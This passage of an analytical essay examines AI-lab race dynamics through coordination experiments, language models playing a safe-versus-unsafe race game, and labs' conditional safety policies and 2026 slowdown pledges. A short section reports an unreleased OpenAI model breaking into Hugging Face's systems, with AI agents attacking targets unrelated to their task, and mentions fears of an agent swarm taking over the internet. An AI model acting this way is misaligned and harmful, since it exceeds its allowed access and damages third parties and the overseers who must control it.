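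The same logic supports standards that are easy at first but still require some sacrifice. For example, labs could keep a commitment to delay each release by two weeks for outside testing without much difficulty, but the delay would be enough of a sacrifice to be informative. Later standards could be stricter. Each new member should be able to see what the others have done, and the others should know that it has seen this. This requires a published record of tests, delays and breaches, because a newcomer that has heard only rumors is in much the same position as the people Weber kept in another room.

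Unlike Weber's waiting players, however, labs outside an agreement can do harm before they join. If the danger depends on the least careful lab, two careful members achieve almost nothing until the last dangerous rival has signed, and they fall behind in the meantime. Growing an agreement slowly therefore makes most sense when its founders have a clear lead, so that outside labs can't yet build the most dangerous systems. It also makes sense when each lab adds separately to the total risk, because then even the first two members reduce it.

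Broken promises set precedents too. If companies weaken their safety policies each time a competitor releases a stronger model, rivals may come to expect this and weaken their own in advance, like the group that lowered its effort whenever someone joined. An agreement can limit the damage by defining a breach beforehand, so that members don't mistake a minor lapse for the start of a collapse. It can also set terms for starting again with fewer members, as two of Weber's managers did to recover.

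## Experiments on AI races, and whether companies behave like the subjects

Most of the evidence on coordination comes from games that are not about AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) came closer to the labs' situation by having people run rival companies in a technological race.

### A race between two companies

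The experimenters recruited people online and put them in pairs. In every round, each person chose Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The two could not talk, but after each round they saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine.

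The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. But at the end, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent cap, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Both companies faced this risk after a tie, but the loser of a race did not.

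Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that a person's taste for gambling, measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries, would predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis, which covers 338 people from the second round on, Unsafe made up 56 percent of choices under both caps, and the lottery choices did not predict how often people chose it.

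In the condition with the 10 percent cap, which the experimenters added later, 64 percent of choices were Unsafe. The 8-point gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison and equals about a third of a standard deviation. But 69 percent of the people in that condition were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two, and the gap is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

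Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. In the clearest one, players who had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in the model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own usual level of Unsafe play, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the association may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than replies to the rival's last move.

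The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, compared with being level. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing it again. This experiment is not enough to conclude that lagging labs take more risks than leading ones.

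### Why Unsafe play stayed common

Suppose each player could only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Two Safe players would average 59 points each, half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point. The other payoffs depend on the cap:

| Cap on the risk | Unsafe against Safe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Critical belief | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
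| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None is high enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

Under the 10 percent cap, a player does best by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At caps of about 13 to 52 percent, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. From about 52 to 92 percent, there is one equilibrium in which both players always choose Safe and another in which both always choose Unsafe, so the 60 and 90 percent conditions resemble stag hunts.

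The 90 percent condition should have been an extremely easy stag hunt, since Safe is the better choice if a player sees just a 3 percent chance that the rival will also choose it. In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment at Brown, where that threshold was 24 percent, 97 percent of students made the efficient choice by the last round. In the race, only 44 percent of choices were Safe, so doubt about what the rival would choose can't fully explain the result.

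One reason is that players could choose Safe in some rounds and Unsafe in others. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race under the 90 percent cap, that move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. Always choosing Safe is therefore no longer an equilibrium when players can mix the two choices.

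A player can deter this by starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move. If the rival opens with Unsafe and also copies, the two take turns choosing Unsafe, and both run a substantial risk. The rival who opened with Unsafe averages about 62 points under the 60 percent cap, slightly more than the 59 from both always choosing Safe, but only about 47 under the 90 percent cap. This fits the results of Fernández Domingos and Han, who compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after opening with Safe or Unsafe. Under the 10 and 60 percent caps, both players open with Unsafe in every equilibrium. Under the 90 percent cap, the only equilibrium is for both to open with Safe and then copy.

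The rule that only winners suffer setbacks gave players another reason to choose Unsafe. If a rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same ties and expects 6.8 points under the 90 percent cap. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds finishes half a step behind, faces no risk and keeps 16.6 points. Some Unsafe choices may therefore have come from people who were content to lose. The rule could also explain part of any tendency to take risks when behind, because a player who never catches up can't suffer a setback from choosing Unsafe.

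Even so, the incentives don't explain the results under the 90 percent cap, where everyone would play Safe in equilibrium among the four strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which people copy strategies that earn more. To match the data, they had to make this imitation very noisy. In the best-fitting version, a person comparing their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches only 62 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 percent. The simulation fits the results but doesn't explain why people responded so weakly to the risk.

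The experiment differs most from the labs' situation in that a setback hurt only the company that suffered it. The labs' coordination problem arises because one company's accident could ruin the others. Suppose a setback to either company had wiped out both players' earnings, and the two companies' setbacks were independent. With fixed strategies and a 60 percent cap, two Unsafe players would then expect to earn 10.9 points each instead of 27.2, and a lone Safe player 2.2 instead of 5.4. The critical belief would fall from 68 to 46 percent. On these numbers, restraint looks harder when a setback hurts only one company than when it ruins both.

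### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the same race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it most often, 83 percent of the time. People chose it 56 percent of the time.

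The models also differed in how they responded to the cap. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of them, each based on ten races per cap. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
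| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the cap rose, consistent with the incentives, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time under the 10 percent cap and almost never under the 90 percent cap, which is close to the best joint outcome in both cases.

A model can match people's average choices and still behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, nearly as often as people did. Pham and colleagues trained one program to predict people's next choices and another to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. The rival's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, though neither program predicted much better than chance. People also varied more. When Pham and colleagues sorted all players' first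 five rounds into eleven common patterns, people produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. An industry simulated with copies of one model would leave out the mix of cautious and reckless players that makes real coordination difficult.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano were tested in larger races. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither pattern resembles the steep decline with group size in the minimum-effort experiments. But this is weak evidence against an effect of group size, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. The comparison is also limited because each company bore only its own setback, so one reckless player didn't spoil the outcome for everyone.

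A single sentence in the instructions could affect the models' choices more than the game itself did. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models using six levels of risk tolerance, from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to Unsafe play. The results of simulating AI companies with language models may therefore reflect how the researcher described the executives.

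It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small one outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. More capable models may do much better, but sensible-looking choices don't establish that. For now, the follow-up is evidence about how these models respond to one set of instructions, and provides little evidence about what executives would do.

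### Teams, managers and competing groups

Participants in the race experiment decided alone, but companies usually decide after several people have discussed the choice. *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2008) tested whether this matters by having groups of five players coordinate for 20 rounds in six games. In some groups each player was one person, and in others each player was a team of three who had to agree on a choice through online chat. Every team member received the full payoff, so each person's incentives were the same in both kinds of group.

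Two of the six games depended on the lowest choice in the group. One used the 1990 payoffs for the minimum-effort game, and the other was harsher, paying nothing to anyone who chose above the minimum:

| Game | Average minimum, individuals | Average minimum, teams | Share of maximum earnings, individuals | Share of maximum earnings, teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 payoffs | 3.9 | 5.8 | 71% | 88% |
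| Nothing for choosing above the minimum | 1.3 | 3.4 | 41% | 65% |

Across all six games, teams earned about 20 percent more per person than individuals. They started with higher choices, agreed on an outcome sooner and were less likely to give up on a good outcome after one disappointing round. But in the game where every equilibrium paid the same, teams and individuals made nearly identical choices. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) published a larger version of the experiment with 1,101 participants, and teams again coordinated much more efficiently than individuals.

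Based on a statistical model of learning, Feri and colleagues think teams did better because they gave more weight to what they would have earned from other choices. A team that has settled on 4 is therefore more likely to notice that everyone could earn more at 7.

This is good news for labs only if they are in a coordination game. Feri and colleagues also review experiments in which teams were more selfish than individuals, for example by sending or returning less money in trust games. In a prisoner's dilemma, belonging to a group moved people toward choices that favored the group. Attention to payoffs helps a team find the efficient equilibrium of a stag hunt, but it should also help the team see that defecting gives it a higher payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. Experiments on individuals may therefore underestimate how much labs would cooperate in a stag hunt and overestimate how much they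 would in a prisoner's dilemma.

A team's voting rule also affects how well it coordinates with others. Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson had pairs of people act as one player in a stag hunt. Pairs did better than individuals when one member's vote was enough to commit the pair to the efficient choice, and worse when both members had to vote for it. If each member independently has a 60 percent chance of voting for the efficient choice, the pair makes that choice 84 percent of the time under the first rule and 36 percent under the second. A lab whose safety team can delay a release by itself is closer to the first rule. If the chief executive, the board and the main investors must all approve a delay, the lab is closer to the second, and may race even if most of its leaders would prefer to slow down.

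Students also have less experience than the people who run companies. *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?* (Cooper, 2006) compared undergraduates with executives studying part-time for a business degree. The executives had at least ten years of work experience, including five as supervisors, and their earnings averaged more than $120,000 a year. Each participant managed a group of employees who had fallen into coordination failure, and could offer them bonuses or send them messages, much as in the experiment by Brandts and Cooper.

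The executives' groups recovered significantly faster. The executives were more likely to use the kind of message that also worked best for the students, but they didn't pay larger bonuses or have a special way of communicating. That supports applying the lessons of student experiments to companies, at least on which methods work, although experienced people may use those methods sooner. But a manager can set employees' pay and has their attention, and no AI lab has that position among its rivals.

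Competition between groups can also help people coordinate within their own group. Feri and colleagues list it among the factors that make efficient outcomes more likely, citing a 2002 experiment by Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel. For AI, much depends on what the groups compete for. If buyers or governments favored whichever alliance of labs had the better safety record, each alliance would have an extra reason to make its least careful member more careful. The United States and China compete mainly over capability, and that rivalry could just as easily help each country's labs coordinate on speed.

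### What the laboratory leaves out

A setback in the race experiment cost a player at most a few pounds, and nobody could lose money they had brought with them. Larger stakes alone would not change the incentives if the prize and the loss grew in proportion. But in a catastrophe, a lab's leaders could lose far more than the profits from winning, including their lives. In the 60 percent condition, with fixed strategies, an additional loss of 37 points (about 74 pence) from a setback would have made Safe the better choice whatever the rival did. Researchers can't ethically threaten people with a loss on the scale of a real disaster, so laboratory experiments can't show whether executives would respond to such a threat or dismiss it as too unlikely to consider.

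The experiment also had no investors. Players kept their own earnings and answered to nobody, while a chief executive who slows down may lose funding or be replaced by someone bolder. Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation gives a rough idea of what such pressure could do. When more profitable strategies reliably replace less profitable ones, the simulated share of Unsafe choices is 98 percent under the 60 percent cap and 2 percent under the 90 percent cap. The human participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under both caps. If investors reward whatever earns most, an industry could be much more reckless than the participants at moderate levels of danger and much more careful at high ones. But that care would require investors to see the danger before an accident, and years of profitable racing might persuade them that there was none.

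Both companies in the race started level, and neither could gain more than half a step in a round. Real labs start with very different amounts of computing power, money and talent. The nearest laboratory evidence is on unequal costs, from *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs* (Brandts, Cooper and Fatas, 2006). Groups of four tried to recover from coordination failure when high effort was cheaper for some members than for others. The mix of costs affected early improvement, but overall the groups recovered in much the same way as groups with equal costs. This suggests labs could coordinate even if safety work is harder for some than for others. An unequal lead is a different obstacle, because the members of those groups had no position to lose. A leading lab that slows down gives its rivals a chance to catch up, and a lagging lab may see a joint slowdown as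 making its disadvantage permanent.

The participants also knew far more than labs do. They saw each of their rival's choices as soon as the round ended, whereas labs may discover a rival's progress months late. They had read the exact formula for the risk, and their screens showed how much they had built up. Even the climate experiments that hid the danger threshold told all players the same range of possible values. Lab leaders disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, and each side can suspect the other of believing whatever suits its business. Researchers could give two players conflicting evidence about the cap and let them argue before the race, to test whether people who disagree about a danger can still agree to be careful or whether the more confident player determines how fast both go.

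## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Some AI companies tell rivals in advance how they would respond to unsafe choices, an option that players in the race experiment did not have. The leading labs publish frontier safety policies that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards it would then need. In parts of these policies, companies also state what they will do if competitors turn out to be more or less careful than they are. In a game with many rounds, a rule for responding to other players' moves is a strategy, and rivals can read this one before choosing their own.

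Many of these clauses are conditional commitments, in which a lab promises to act in a stated way only if its rivals do, or only until they stop. Some commit the lab to raising its safeguards when its rivals have better ones, and others let it relax them when a rival's are worse.

### When a promise should have conditions

The two-lab example shows why a lab might want either kind of policy. In the stag hunt with the 87 percent threshold, an unconditional promise by A to invest in safety is enough to get B to invest too, provided B believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise gives B a reason to skimp on safety, because B earns 7.2 by doing so and A will never respond.

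Suppose A instead promises to invest until it catches B skimping, and then to skimp too. If payoffs build up evenly over the period and A takes a fraction f of it to respond, B averages 7.2f + 4(1 − f) by skimping. That is less than the 5 it gets from mutual investment if f is below about 0.31. A downward condition like this can therefore keep both labs investing even in a dilemma, if they detect cheating quickly.

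A conditional promise also makes trust less risky in the stag hunt. If A needs a quarter of the period to notice that B is skimping and do the same, A loses about 0.33 instead of 1.3 by wrongly trusting B. A's critical belief, the lowest probability of B investing at which A should invest too, falls from 87 to 62 percent. But A may misjudge B and cut its own safety investment for no good reason, and this becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows.

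### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI says it fears that the last stage of development will become a race without time for precautions.

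If rivals believed OpenAI's promise to help a careful competitor, it could do more than any other clause to slow a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts its safety level to stay in front. A competitor's promise to help removes that pressure, and it also gives the leader a reason to be careful, since only careful projects qualify. OpenAI later described the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

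But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A company near the end of a race can easily persuade itself that its rival is less careful or further from success than it looks. Outsiders would have no way to show that the condition had been met.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. Its new statement of principles left out the promise, though the charter was still on its website in June. Earlier in April, chief executive Sam Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Helping a single project finish first fits poorly with that view.

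### Anthropic's pause and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy paired each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it included a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if another frontier developer reached one of these levels, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

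Anthropic (2026) dropped the pause in version 3.0, released on February 24. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4 of July 8, says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

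Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Three commitments connect the two:

1. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
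2. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models until it does.
3. If a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

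The first two apply only to very advanced systems. "Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

The second commitment is the right strategy for a stag hunt, since Anthropic promises to be careful once it knows that everyone else is. But as in the minimum-effort game, doubt about one competitor's safeguards is enough to cancel the commitment. If four relevant competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four have them is only 41 percent, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one.

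None of the three requires a delay in what may be the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one lab is careless. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It may also defend going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the existing risk from other companies' models. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to win regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

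The change angered many people who had taken the pause seriously. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider labs' safety promises worthless. Critics ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Some also recall employees presenting the pause as a firm promise that outsiders could use to judge the company.

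Whether the promise to pause was worth keeping depends partly on which game the labs are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would probably not have restrained Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic might have lost customers to them until it used the exception. In a stag hunt, the promise was valuable because any rival that believed it would have had a selfish reason to be careful too. The critics' point about precedent holds in both games. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected others to be careless, even though it had not yet seen the situation it feared and the footnote already let it respond if that situation arose.

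The policy has also changed often, with nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026, according to its changelog. Some revisions made it stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the trust request outside reviews. Others made it looser, such as one in May 2025 that no longer required the company to secure its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. A rival trying to predict Anthropic's behavior therefore also has to predict how the policy will change.

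### Clauses that allow a lower standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) allows the company to reduce its safeguards in response to a rival's release. It may do so if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in a dangerous area without comparable safeguards, and the reduction applies to the safeguards OpenAI requires in that area. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a route without precedent.

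To invoke the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid "a race to the bottom", it must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape". According to the framework, once a rival has raised the baseline risk, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it.

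Fortune (2025) reported that this was among the parts of the framework that drew criticism. The conditions are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are met. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the chief executive or a delegate can reject or bypass. A board committee oversees the decisions.

The advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether an ordinary release is safe enough. This doesn't count as an adjustment, so OpenAI doesn't have to announce it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may redact or summarize them.

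Google DeepMind's condition was broader and vaguer. In February 2025 the company said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, because some safeguards benefit society much less if only one lab has them. Google DeepMind (2025) also presented its recommended security levels as the minimum for the whole field, and noted that its own security might go further in places. Google published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, on April 17.

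Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model can't uniquely enable something that a rival's product already makes possible, so one company's careless release could lower the risk level of another's model without anyone invoking a special clause.

The main clauses differ in who can check them as well as in their direction:

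| Clause | Direction | Trigger | Who judges | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Steps aside | A careful project is close to AGI | OpenAI | No disclosure promised |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 to 2026 | Mostly unconditional, with a downward exception from October 2024 | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic | The policy and, from 2024, summaries of its reports |
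| Anthropic in the lead, 2026 | Careful only while ahead | No competitor is close | Anthropic | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions |
| Anthropic and careful rivals, 2026 | Upward | All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Anthropic | The same reports |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause, 2025 | Downward | One rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Public notice of the change |
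| Google DeepMind's condition, 2025 | Downward | Other organizations don't adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | No notice specified |

Anthropic has to raise its standards to match its competitors only if all of them are careful, while OpenAI may relax its standards if any one of its competitors is not. If OpenAI has four rivals and each is independently 80 percent likely to keep high standards, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one will not, which would allow OpenAI to relax its own.

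### How one low standard spreads

Imagine four labs, A to D, whose models each carry an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The combined annual risk is 3.9 percent. D then releases a model with weak safeguards and a 10 percent risk, which raises the total to 12.7 percent. A, B and C all have clauses like OpenAI's, and each decides it can accept a 5 percent risk because that is still half of D's.

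The total risk rises to 16.2 percent when A relaxes, to 19.6 percent when B does, and to 22.8 percent when C does. Each of the three can truthfully say that it is more careful than D and that its own change adds little compared with the existing risk. Together, though, they have added 10.2 percentage points, more than the 8.7 that D added.

A strict reading of OpenAI's clause would not allow this, because an extra 3.5 points is surely a meaningful increase. But the framework doesn't quantify "meaningfully", and a company under pressure would be judging its own case. The clause does far less harm if the labs' risks overlap. For example, if D's model already gives terrorists all the help they could get from A's, relaxing A's safeguards against that misuse adds almost no risk. The clause is hard to defend for accidents in which a lab loses control of its own system, because D's carelessness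 does not make A's system safer.

The requirement to stay stricter than the rival does limit how far precautions can fall. Labs with this clause can relax their precautions in response to D but can't go below D's level, and if all four had the clause and judged each other correctly, none of them could be the first to relax. But they could misjudge each other, because a lab knows its own precautions in detail and sees its rivals' only from outside. Two equally careful labs could each conclude that the other was less careful.

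### The first test of OpenAI's Critical level

Under the same framework, if a model reaches a Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This rule doesn't mention rivals. The company had to apply it for the first time in the summer of 2026.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the measures the company then took, none of which it made conditional on what competitors did. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to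 release next. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with a significant number of research tasks involving Astra. Its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

This is some evidence that an unconditional rule can significantly set back a lab in a race. It is hard to tell how much the rule contributed, because OpenAI's model had just broken into another firm's systems, which gave the company other reasons to stop. The pause was also partial, and OpenAI judged for itself when it had done enough. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and was describing the safeguards for its release.

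Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached them. Rewriting a rule just as it starts to bind may be sensible, since the company knows much more about the danger than when it wrote the rule, but to a rival it looks much like backing out unless the new version is clearly at least as strict. In November, two months after the first public calls for a joint slowdown, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all labs would share.

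### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

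That last promise has no exception for careless rivals, so it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's adjustment clause, Google DeepMind's condition or Anthropic's statement that it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. But the companies set their own thresholds. A company that measures only the risk its model adds to the risk from everyone else's models can change its threshold in response to rivals and still say it has kept the promise.

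METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies, all of them among the 20 signatories. The other eight signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, are not on the list. Anthropic and OpenAI had policies in 2023, before the summit, and Google DeepMind published its first in the month of the summit. Meta published its policy shortly before the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready in time and did not publish a full version until August 2025.

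Publishing a policy is the easiest part of the promise to check, and it shows little about whether a company would stop. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), found the latest version better overall than the previous one, with a higher security standard and a new, lower tier of capabilities to track. But it called the new governance section thin and concluded that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

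Anthropic has gone further in opening its decisions to outsiders. It has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, though the review covers only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. It must also have an outside expert assess any risk report on a highly capable model if the public version omits important information. That expert sees a nearly complete text and may publish criticisms. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would learn more from such a review than from the policy, because the reviewer gains nothing by reassuring the rival.

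Laws have begun to penalize companies for breaking some of these promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published promise can now lead to a fine. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a lab can still legally withdraw a promise it finds too expensive, but its rivals will find out.

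## The 2026 pledges to slow down and the White House Accord

Labs' published safety policies mostly cover what each company will do about its own models. In the second half of 2026, employees and chief executives took up the idea that all the leading labs should slow down at once.

### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories wanted government help with tools for pacing AI development because industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time". They did not promise to slow down, and the statement set no speed, deadline or penalty.

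Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of how the government was already treating the labs. Over the previous two months, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The government could therefore already stop a release, although it had few published rules for doing so.

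John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge made a large difference in the minimum-effort experiments, where a recommendation worked only when everyone heard it together. But the employees made two beliefs public, that many people inside rival labs wanted the option of slowing down and that, in the words of OpenAI's Leo Gao, "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A lab that read both learned that its rivals might like a joint slowdown but would not go first.

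### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

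The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

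Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to make them take it too. The second step needs the rest of the industry and, for some kinds of coordination, government support. The third needs other countries. Anthropic unilaterally promised to make itself easier to observe, but left the industry to agree on limits on speed. This division makes sense if the labs are in a stag hunt, because letting evaluators in hurts a lab much less than falling behind, and helps rivals decide whether to trust it.

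*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that xAI's Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development.

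Those words committed neither company to a date or an amount. They also fail Aumann's test, since a company that planned to race would want its rivals to slow down just as much. Altman had at least changed his position publicly. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration who said, after the Hugging Face breach, that his company might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

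### Evaluators inside Anthropic

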